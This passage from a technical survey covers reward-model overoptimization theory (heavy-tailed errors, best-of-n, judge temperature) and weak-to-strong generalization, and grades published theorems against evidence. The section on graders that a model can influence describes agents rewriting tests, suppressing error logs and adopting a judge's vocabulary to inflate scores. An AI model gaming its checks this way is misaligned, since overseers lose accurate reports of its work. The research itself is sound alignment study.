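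The noise model still explains the start of the curve. The largest of n normally distributed scores grows roughly as √(2 log n), and the KL divergence grows roughly as log n. Both rewards should therefore rise about in proportion to d at first, with the gold reward rising less steeply. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of optimization that goes into selecting noise. This is plausible, but they inferred the noise from the slopes and did not measure it separately. Later theories, such as that of Aouad and colleagues, try to predict whole curves.

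The two coefficients may call for different remedies. A developer can collect fresh judgments during optimization and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Retraining does not reduce the losses that α reflects, including those from independent noise.

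"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a model's output as its gold reward, so its experiment leaves out any mismatch between that model and what people want. It also cautions that its language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that its curves may not hold for models that can.

### The same curve without a reward model

Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, skip the reward model and train the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

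Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When the method allowed large changes, models often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three algorithms. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula. The rise and fall in quality is therefore better established than the exact formula. It also occurs without a separate reward model and with a judge from a different family than the proxy.

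### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when such errors are more common. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability T(t) that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(at)T(t) grows without limit for every a > 0.

Developers often penalize KL divergence from the original model during reinforcement learning, partly to limit the effect of the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely. If the original model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are other models with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

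The proof constructs such a model. Choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t, and scale down the probability of all other answers to compensate. The high-scoring answers now contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) log(1/T(t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence vanishes as t increases. For c = 10, the exact divergences are:

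| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | KL if T(t) = t^(−3) | KL if T(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the exponential tail, the same gain always requires about 10 nats, while with the heavy tail the requirement falls almost to zero. In the last row, the model gives an extreme answer once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before. If the gold reward is light-tailed, such a small change can't noticeably raise its average, and nearly all the gain in proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. This part of their theory doesn't require the error to be independent of the gold reward.

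Their result for light tails does require independence. If the gold reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward of the optimal model without bound.

Tails matter in best-of-n too. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study gold rewards that have a maximum, as when an answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose half of all answers are right, with gold reward 1, and half are wrong, with gold reward 0. An answer with proxy reward s is either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The odds that it is right are the ratio of the frequencies of these two errors. For three error distributions with a scale of 1, the chance that the answer is right is:

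| Proxy reward | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

If errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is far rarer than one of 9, so a high score is strong evidence of a right answer. With a Laplace distribution, larger errors become rarer by a constant factor per unit. With a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally common, so an extreme score gives almost no information about whether the answer is right. Independent heavy-tailed errors can therefore make the gold reward rise and then fall, but only back to its starting level.

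### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on generated text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

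Because random sampling seldom reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best ones scored only modestly higher than ordinary text and were extremely improbable under the Llama model. Producing the top sequence 1 percent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average proxy reward by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy reward rises greatly with almost no KL divergence.

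Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and future reward signals may differ. Trading profits, for example, are naturally heavy-tailed, and clipping them would teach a trading agent to ignore huge gains and losses. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that catastrophic models exist. Whether training finds one depends on how the training is done, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both become large.

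Later work has mostly created heavy tails instead of finding them in existing reward models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore raised the size of the proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it with a KL penalty. The score from a stronger reward model, which they treated as the gold reward, rose and then collapsed. It was much more stable when they replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. In the last row of the table of thresholds, where the KL divergence is 0.0003, the Rényi divergence of order 2 would be about 18.

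In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in an 8-billion-parameter reward model by searching for odd token sequences. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew heavier as the model learned to exploit those weaknesses. Tails measured before training may therefore understate the extremes that appear during it. But Kwa and colleagues' theorem applies only if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, which this experiment doesn't show.

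*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but it uses "heavy" differently from Kwa and colleagues. Its rewards have a fixed maximum, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to that maximum. Its estimates are therefore not evidence of the unbounded errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. The paper does report that the true reward declined at large n in several experiments.

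The tail of the scores may be the wrong thing to measure for best-of-n, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. Raising each score to the 8th power while keeping its sign doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n would pick the same answers. Gui and colleagues show that, for any error distribution, if the gold reward falls as n grows, then somewhere in the ranking higher-scoring answers must be worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

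They looked for such failures in 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation, where one reward model did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others did worse than random choice from the start, losing 7.6 to 17.1 points by n = 32. One of these three had 340 billion parameters, and another was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the family in which Kwa and colleagues had found light tails.

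Gui and colleagues then tested which measurements could identify the cases where a lower limit on n would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the spread of the highest scores scored 0.36, the correctness of the top-scoring answers 0.98, and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy 0.97. But choosing the best of 32 answers amounts to only 2.5 nats of optimization, and a defect confined to the top thousandth of answers has little effect until n approaches 1,000. The low failure rate therefore doesn't carry over to the stronger optimization that Gao and colleagues studied.

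### Errors that depend on the gold reward

If real errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of the gold reward, because the features that earn an answer an undeserved high score may also make it worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open models.

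Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. In one of their models, the gold reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the proxy reward exceeds a high threshold m, the average gold reward is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this is the share from the independent-noise model. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the gold reward varies more than the error (a > b), which guarantees that a + c is positive and the gold reward keeps rising. Otherwise, a sufficiently negative covariance would make the gold reward fall. They call the rising case benign because the gold reward still increases even as the proxy gradually stops distinguishing among the best-scoring answers.

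In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other model, the error is heavy-tailed, and the largest errors tend to accompany the smallest gold rewards. The gold reward is never negative and averages 1 before selection. For one choice of settings, selecting answers with a proxy reward above 20 reduces the average gold reward to about 0.0025. If the errors were independent of the gold reward, a heavy tail could only return the average to its starting level, so the dependence causes the drop below 1. A lighter tail makes the gold reward fall faster in this model, contrary to the usual intuition about tails. But Majka and El-Mhamdi built this example to show what is possible, and they don't fit it to a reward model.

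Gui and colleagues show that the gold reward can fall even when all errors are normally distributed, if the size of the errors depends on the gold reward. Suppose half of all answers are right, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. An answer with a proxy reward of 1 is right 69 percent of the time, but this drops to 45 percent at a proxy reward of 3 and 14 percent at 4, because nearly all the extreme scores come from the group with larger errors. Selecting for a high proxy reward can therefore give a lower gold reward than picking an answer at random, even though no error is heavy-tailed. This explanation fits the evidence better than the heavy-tailed one, but it remains to be shown that reward models make larger errors on worse answers.

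Maier and colleagues argue that severe failure is the plausible default under strong optimization. Dependent errors can cause it, but the measurements so far don't show that they usually do. Maier and colleagues add that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues' formula did predict part of the curve in advance, and Gui and colleagues chose useful limits on n from separate data. But both methods need a trustworthy gold reward to calibrate against, and developers will lack one for tasks that people can't judge.

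### Grades

| Theorem | Grade |
|---|---|
| Independent normal error: gold reward never falls | Missed |
| Independent light-tailed error: gold reward grows without bound | Missed |
| Correlated normal error with a > b: gold reward keeps rising | Missed |
| Heavy-tailed proxy reward: unlimited gain at vanishing KL divergence | Untested |
| Heavy-tailed error tied to low gold reward: gold reward falls to its minimum | Untested |
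| Normal error that is larger for worse answers: gold reward can fall below its starting level | Explained afterwards |

The first three theorems are "missed" rather than "contradicted" because nobody cited here used them to claim that real reward models are safe to optimize. Gao et al. and Kwa et al. used the mismatch to argue that the assumptions must be wrong.

The two heavy-tail theorems are untested because researchers have not found an ordinary reward model that clearly meets their conditions. Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that heavy-tailed rewards can make a KL penalty fail in small models, but the collapse came as the KL divergence grew rather than as it approached zero. The last theorem only qualitatively matches the fall that Gao and colleagues had measured four years earlier. Gao and colleagues' formulas are not graded because they are empirical laws that were not derived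 from a toy model.

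## Solvable models that forecast reward curves in language models

Gao and colleagues' fitted formulas don't explain why reward curves have the shape they do. Three later theories use solvable models to derive how the gold reward should change as a developer draws more answers, trusts the proxy more or collects more preference data. The theorists then compared these predictions with results from language models.

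### An imperfect judge in linear regression

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) reduces this arrangement to linear regression. A fixed linear rule, called the teacher, generates noisy training data. Bayesian regression on these data gives a normal distribution of possible answers to each new question, and a draw from this distribution represents an answer sampled from a language model. The judge is another linear rule, and an answer's proxy reward r is minus its squared distance from the answer the judge's rule gives.

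The developer draws n answers and selects one at random, with probability proportional to

exp(r/T).

The temperature T, which is separate from the temperature a language model uses to generate text, controls how much the selection depends on the judge. At T = 0 the method is best-of-n, and at a very high T all the answers are about equally likely to be selected. The error is the expected squared distance between the selected answer and the teacher's.

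Halder and Pehlevan solve the model for inputs with many dimensions, but a single question is enough to show how it behaves. Suppose the sampled answers are centered on the right one with a variance of 1, while the judge's preferred answer is off by some amount. The expected errors are:

| Judge's mistake | One answer | Best of 2 | Best of unlimited answers | Best temperature for unlimited answers | Error at that temperature |
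|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.44 | 3.8 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 4 | 14 | 0.94 |

In best-of-n, the selected answer moves toward the judge's preferred one as n grows, so the error approaches the square of the judge's mistake. A judge that is off by 1.2 helps at first by rejecting the most extreme answers, but with a large enough n, the selected answer reproduces the judge's mistake. In this example, if the judge's mistake exceeds about 0.71, increasing n eventually raises the error, and the best temperature is above zero. A higher temperature keeps some of the judge's benefit without fully adopting its preference, and the best temperature rises as the judge gets worse.

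Sometimes a less accurate judge is the most useful one. Suppose the right answer is 10, but the regression's prior has pulled the model's average answer down to 9. With unlimited answers and a temperature of twice the variance, the best judge scores 11 highest, because its overestimate cancels the model's bias.

If the judge agrees with the teacher exactly, the error of best-of-n falls as 1/n². Among n answers, the closest to the right one lies at a distance of roughly 1/n, and the error is the square of that distance. Doubling the number of answers therefore cuts the error to a quarter, while more training data changes only the constant factor. Halder and Pehlevan conclude that a developer with a very good judge can gain more from drawing more answers than from adding training data, although this advantage shrinks as the task gets noisier. They leave the comparison open for language models.

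They did test the other results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Error here is the chance that the selected answer is wrong. When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model judged Llama's answers with a simple prompt, the error was lowest with a limited number of answers and an intermediate temperature. A more detailed prompt made the same model a better judge, and the best temperature fell, as it does in the regression.

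In a further test, the judge was a model trained to check each step of a solution. The error of best-of-n then fell as a power of n, but with a different exponent from the one in the 1/n² law. Halder and Pehlevan account for this with a more general law,

error ∝ n^(−2/(1+β)),

where the coverage exponent β describes how thinly the model's answers cover the neighborhood of the right one. A normal distribution has β = 0, which gives 1/n² again. With β = 3, the error would fall only as 1/√n, so halving it would take four times as many answers instead of 1.4 times. The general law fits the language-model data, but it could fit many falling curves because β can take many values. A match with 1/n² would have been much stronger evidence.

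The finite best number of answers and the power law both get the grade "explained afterwards", because other researchers had already seen such patterns in language models. Halder and Pehlevan present the best temperature as a new observation, but Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had already tuned the same temperature for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and avoided the decline that best-of-n caused. Only the finding that a better judge lowers the best temperature gets the grade "predicted", with a qualitative match in one research-size model. This prediction is not very risky, because most people would expect a better judge to deserve more trust.

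### A ceiling set by preference data

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one by treating reward optimization as a selection problem. In their model, every possible response has its own gold reward, which comes independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, and uses them to pick a relevant response. The resulting policy may differ from one that ignores rewards by a KL divergence of at most K. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

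σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the braces comes from the divergence budget. A policy that ignores rewards gets the average reward, and moving K nats away from it can raise the mean of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). This bound matches the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues measured at the start of their curves.

The second term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the developer has no information about the others. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), so even a perfect ranking of the compared responses can't improve on the average by much more than σ√(2 log(2pM)).

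With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, about 6,000 of the compared responses are relevant, and the gain is at most 4.17σ however large K is. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this ceiling only to 4.33σ. With the original 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising once K exceeds about 8.7 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-16,000 sampling. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the divergence budget in proportion to log(pM).

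They also prove that a suitable dataset and proxy come within a factor of √2 of the ceiling as the budget and the data grow without limit. The example is far from that limit, since the leading term of the guarantee is 2.0σ, less than half the ceiling.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared 300 pairs of answers for each prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the peak of the gold reward for each proxy. They also reweighted the sampled answers by their proxy rewards, which approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and in some runs they added noise that changed about a third of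 the labels.

The peak grew slowly with the data, and the formula a + b√(log M) fit it well. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, the formula explained between 94.7 and 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, with the best fit for the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n. Formulas proportional to M or √M did much worse. A plain logarithm was harder to rule out, because √(log M) and log M are almost linearly related over this range of M. For the smallest proxy, the difference between them was never statistically significant, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fit slightly better. With clean labels, the results for the larger proxies favored the square root.

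The gold rewards were not normally distributed on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, so the law seems to hold even when that assumption fails. But the fit is weaker numerical support for the theory than it looks. Both a and b were fitted to the data, and nobody has measured p for real prompts, so the theory predicts only the curve's shape, not its height.

A bigger problem is that the toy model's assumptions don't produce this growth under the experiment's design. Each answer in the training data appeared in only one pair. In the toy model, a response that has won its only comparison is on average 0.56σ better than the mean, and comparisons between other responses provide no more information about it. The gain would therefore never exceed 0.56σ, however large M became. (The proof of the lower bound avoids this limit by comparing every response in a small set with every other.)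 So the mechanism in the proof doesn't explain the formula's successful forecast. Real proxies probably improve with more data because they learn features that carry over from one answer to another, whereas the toy model's responses have nothing in common.

The theory also doesn't describe overoptimization. It bounds the gain that any policy can reach, and a policy can stay within that bound whether its gold reward is rising or falling. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each response's gold reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, a policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, so allowing more optimization never does harm. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget larger than log(pM) risks overoptimization, but they base that warning on earlier experiments, not on their theorem.

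The slow growth of the peak as preference data increases is graded "predicted" for research-size proxies, based on a qualitative match. The decline after the peak is graded "missed".

### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues make a claim about the whole curve. They rank a model's answers by proxy reward and give each answer a quantile q between 0 and 1, so that q = 0.9 means it scores higher than 90 percent of answers. Let g(q) be the gold reward at quantile q. The best of n answers has a quantile with density nq^(n−1), so its expected gold reward is

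G(n) = ∫ g(q) n q^(n−1) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

They prove that for any bounded gold reward that is never negative, G either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. G can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Their method for finding the best n, HedgeTune, is based on this theorem. It takes a sample of answers with known gold rewards and looks for the point where the slope of G is zero.

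A short calculation disproves the theorem. Let the gold reward be

g(q) = 0.2816q − 0.5q² + 0.2601q³.

This is bounded and never negative for q between 0 and 1. The average of q^j under best-of-n is n/(n + j), which gives

G(n) = 0.2816·n/(n + 1) − 0.5·n/(n + 2) + 0.2601·n/(n + 3).

| n | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0392 |
| 2 | 0.0418 |
| 10 | 0.0394 |
| 50 | 0.0407 |

The curve rises, falls and rises again. Khalaf and colleagues use the slope of g at q = 0 and q = 1 to identify which of the four shapes applies. Both slopes are positive here, so their rule would wrongly classify this case as steady improvement. HedgeTune could also go wrong, since the slope of G is zero at the low point near n = 10 as well as at the peak near n = 2.

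The proof misapplies a classical result about sign changes. If a fixed function of q is averaged over a family of distributions, such as those of best-of-n, the result bounds how often the average can change sign as n varies. Khalaf and colleagues use it on a function that itself changes with n, so the bound doesn't apply.

The classical result does support a weaker theorem. Integrating by parts gives the slope of G as

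G′(n) = ∫ g′(q) (−log q) qⁿ dq.

The function g′(q)(−log q) doesn't depend on n, and it changes sign exactly where g′ does. As n grows under best-of-n, the expected gold reward therefore can't switch between rising and falling more often than g, the gold reward along the proxy's ranking, does. In the counterexample, g rises, falls and rises again. If g switches at most once, for instance because only the highest-scoring answers are bad, the original conclusion holds.

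Khalaf and colleagues did not add this condition when they presented the work at NeurIPS 2025. Their slides still state, informally, that the expected gold reward has at most one extremum for any method that increasingly favors high proxy rewards. The slides also report that HedgeTune reduced reward hacking on difficult multiple-choice tests with 8-billion-parameter reward models. The flaw in the theorem doesn't invalidate such results, because HedgeTune works whenever the curve has a single peak, and a developer who already has the gold rewards can plot the curve to check.

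The claim gets the grade "contradicted", although the contradiction comes from arithmetic rather than from a large model. In Gao and colleagues' riddle, the gold reward fell and then recovered for single answers, but not on average. It isn't known how often a real reward model's average curve turns more than once.

### How a possibility became inevitable

Even if the theorem were correct, it would not show that reward hacking is inevitable, because three of its four shapes involve no decline after an initial improvement. Yet Khalaf and colleagues titled the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", and their abstract describes a rise followed by a decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods.

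*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, repeats the stronger version. It reports that Khalaf and colleagues showed this pattern to be "inevitable for a broad class of such methods", and it leaves out the other three shapes. This summary supports the survey's larger argument that reward hacking is a structural consequence of reducing complex human goals to a simple score. A reader who knew only the survey would think that someone had proved best-of-n must eventually fail with any imperfect reward model.

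Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reads the paper more carefully, listing all four shapes and noting that an imperfect proxy doesn't by itself force any one of them. For example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold reward gives the wrong scores but still ranks outputs perfectly, so it does no harm under best-of-n. Wahi doesn't mention the flaw in the proof.

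### Graders that a model can influence

All three theories assume that the model generating the answers and the judge scoring them are fixed before selection begins. Systems that optimize against a judge often violate this assumption. Wahi describes a production system, reported in 2026, in which an optimizer repeatedly revised a prompt to satisfy an automated judge. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's acceptance rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

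Besides adjusting the wording of its answers, an agent can game its score by interfering with how it is judged. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent asked to write software that passes a set of tests may rewrite the tests or suppress the error log that would reveal a failure, so that the score no longer measures the work. None of the three models includes an action that changes the judge. In Halder and Pehlevan's model, the judge's error on a given question is the same whatever the answers are. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the comparisons are complete before the policy chooses anything.

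Best-of-n can select cheating if the unmodified model sometimes cheats, but training can make cheating far more common. Suppose a model tampers with its tests once in a million attempts. Best-of-1,000 would include such an attempt in only about 0.1 percent of tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewards successful tampering could make it common, and the theory would then no longer describe the model generating the answers. Developers also repair their judges when they discover an exploit, and the model may then adapt to the new judge. Wahi treats these as separate processes and warns that a defense against one may not control the others.

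The three theories are untested for this kind of training. Khalaf and colleagues' framework could represent a model that already cheats, since the model's cheating answers would lower the gold reward near q = 1. But the developer would have to measure g again after each round of training, using a gold reward that the model cannot influence.

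## Strong models trained by weak supervisors

People can't supply a gold reward for work they don't understand. If a future system writes a million lines of complicated code, its users may be unable to tell whether the code does what they asked or is safe to run. Developers would then be training the system on judgments from supervisors less capable than it is. The system might learn to repeat the supervisors' mistakes, or it might use what it already knows to do better than their labels.

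Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using small models in place of the human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small pre-trained model (the teacher) on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model (the student) on the teacher's labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

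PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. In one experiment the teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier that scored 56.6 percent on ImageNet. The student scored 64.2 percent and its ceiling was 74.9 percent, so it recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, a PGR of 42 percent.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and the results depended heavily on the task:

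| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

Different remedies worked for different tasks. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. In chess, they got better results by training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. Results were worst on reward modeling, the task closest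 to how developers align models today. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Theorists soon looked for the simplest model in which a student outperforms its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen in random-feature models, where the hidden layer is random and frozen. The teacher and student have the same architecture except for width. The teacher has few hidden units and learns the task from unlimited correct data, so all its error comes from its small size. The student has many more units and is trained only on the teacher's outputs.

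If the student trained forever, it would reproduce the teacher exactly. But gradient descent learns some patterns much faster than others. When the target consists of fast patterns and the teacher's errors are spread over many slow ones, the student learns the target before the errors.

A case with two speeds shows the effect. Measure errors so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. Suppose the teacher captures the target at 0.9 of its true strength and adds spurious patterns with a total squared size of 0.09. Its error is 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.1. If the student learns the target 100 times as fast as the spurious patterns, then in suitable units of time its error is

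(1 − 0.9(1 − e^(−t)))² + 0.09(1 − e^(−0.01t))².

| Time | Error from the unlearned part of the target | Error copied from the teacher | Student's total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.00001 | 0.186 |
| 7 | 0.0102 | 0.0004 | 0.0106 |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0139 | 0.0239 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0360 | 0.0460 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

At its lowest, the student's error is about a tenth of the teacher's. It can't fall much further because the student gets at most 0.9 of the target from its teacher, and the missing 0.1 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the error.

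Medvedev and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind always applies in their model. A student that starts from zero can only shrink the teacher's output, by different amounts for different patterns. Geometrically, its function stays inside a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher's function. If the teacher's error is L, the point in this ball closest to the target has an error of

¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²,

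which is close to L² when L is small. For L = 0.1 it is 0.0092. This limit doesn't apply to a student that starts from useful pre-trained weights, as the students of Burns and colleagues did, because such a student knows things that its teacher never told it.

### When the error is squared

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows when a student can reach this limit. The inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the hidden units use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The target is a spherical harmonic, a polynomial pattern of a single degree, such as the product of two input coordinates (degree 2). The teacher has d^α hidden units, and the student is infinitely wide.

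If α exceeds the target's degree k and the student stops training at the right time, the teacher's error scales as d^(−(α−k)) and the student's error as the square of that. Ignoring constant factors, which the theorem doesn't specify, a teacher error of 0.1 corresponds to a student error of about 0.01, and a teacher error of 0.01 to about 0.0001. Students improve on better teachers by a larger factor. Oliveira and Paquette prove the result for formulas that approximate the two errors, and they assume the approximation becomes exact in high dimensions. The approximation closely matched their simulations in 8 to 28 dimensions. They also prove the same rate for other activation functions, provided the function can express a pattern of the target's degree.

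The squared rate depends on when training stops and on what the target contains. Ignoring constant factors, a teacher error of 0.1 leads to these student errors:

| Situation | Student's error |
|---|---|
| The student stops before it has learned the target | Near 1 |
| The target has one degree and the student stops at the right time | 0.01 |
| The student stops somewhat late | Between 0.01 and 0.1 |
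| The target mixes two degrees that need different stopping times | 0.02 in one example |
| The student trains until it has learned the teacher's errors | 0.1 |
| Most of the teacher's error is a part of the target that it is too small to represent | Lower than 0.1 by at most a constant factor |

The fourth row comes from a target that is mostly degree 2 with a small degree-4 part. In 100 dimensions, the student needs roughly 10,000 times as long to learn the degree-4 part as the degree-2 part. By then it has also copied some of the teacher's errors, and the best possible student error scales as L^(5/3) instead of L².

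The last row matters most for supervising superhuman systems. Oliveira and Paquette write that the student can't recover "what the teacher could not represent". If a teacher is too small to represent any of the target, both errors stay near 1 at every stopping time.

### Noisy and badly tuned teachers

The squared rate isn't a general law even for random-feature models. It assumes a teacher trained on unlimited data, and a teacher that has overfitted a noisy dataset leaves the student much more to correct. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how fast each model's error falls as the teacher gets more data, when both models are trained with a ridge penalty instead of early stopping.

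If the teacher's penalty and width are already optimal, the student's error can't fall at a faster rate than the teacher's. But if noise dominates the teacher's error because its penalty is too weak, a suitable student's error always falls at a faster rate. In the extreme case, the teacher's error never falls, while the student's falls at the best rate any method could achieve. For one natural choice of settings, that rate is n^(−2/3), where n is the number of the teacher's training examples, so ten times the data cuts the student's error by 78 percent. Wu and colleagues' formulas for the student's error closely matched experiments on synthetic data and on MNIST.

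In a related linear setting, Wu and Sahai proved in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025) that a student can learn to classify well even when its teacher's labels are barely better than guesses. With other parameter settings, the student also ends up guessing. A student can average out noise that has no pattern, so the teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well the student does.

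### Students that learn features

In all these models, the student's features are fixed. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a student that learns its own. Each input has three patches, two with a signal about the correct label and one with noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard. The teacher is a linear network that can use only the easy ones, while the student, a two-layer convolutional network, can use both.

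Suppose that 600 of 1,000 examples contain only easy signals, 300 contain both easy and hard signals, and 100 contain only hard signals. The teacher labels the first 900 correctly and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 95 percent. Hard signals appear in 400 examples, and about 350 of these have the right label. The student can therefore learn what the hard signals mean and use them to classify the examples on which the teacher guessed.

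This student learns something that its teacher can't represent, which was impossible in Oliveira and Paquette's model. The teacher uses the easy signals to label many examples that also contain the hard ones, and the student learns the hard signals from those examples. Human supervision could work this way only if there were enough cases where good work has both simple signs that people can recognize and subtler ones.

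The amount of data changes how the student succeeds. When data are scarce, the student memorizes noise. Oh and colleagues prove that it can still reach low error with enough examples but does badly with fewer. When data are plentiful, it can reach almost zero test error while still disagreeing with many of the teacher's wrong labels. In their experiments, training the student until it fit every label raised its error back to about the teacher's level.

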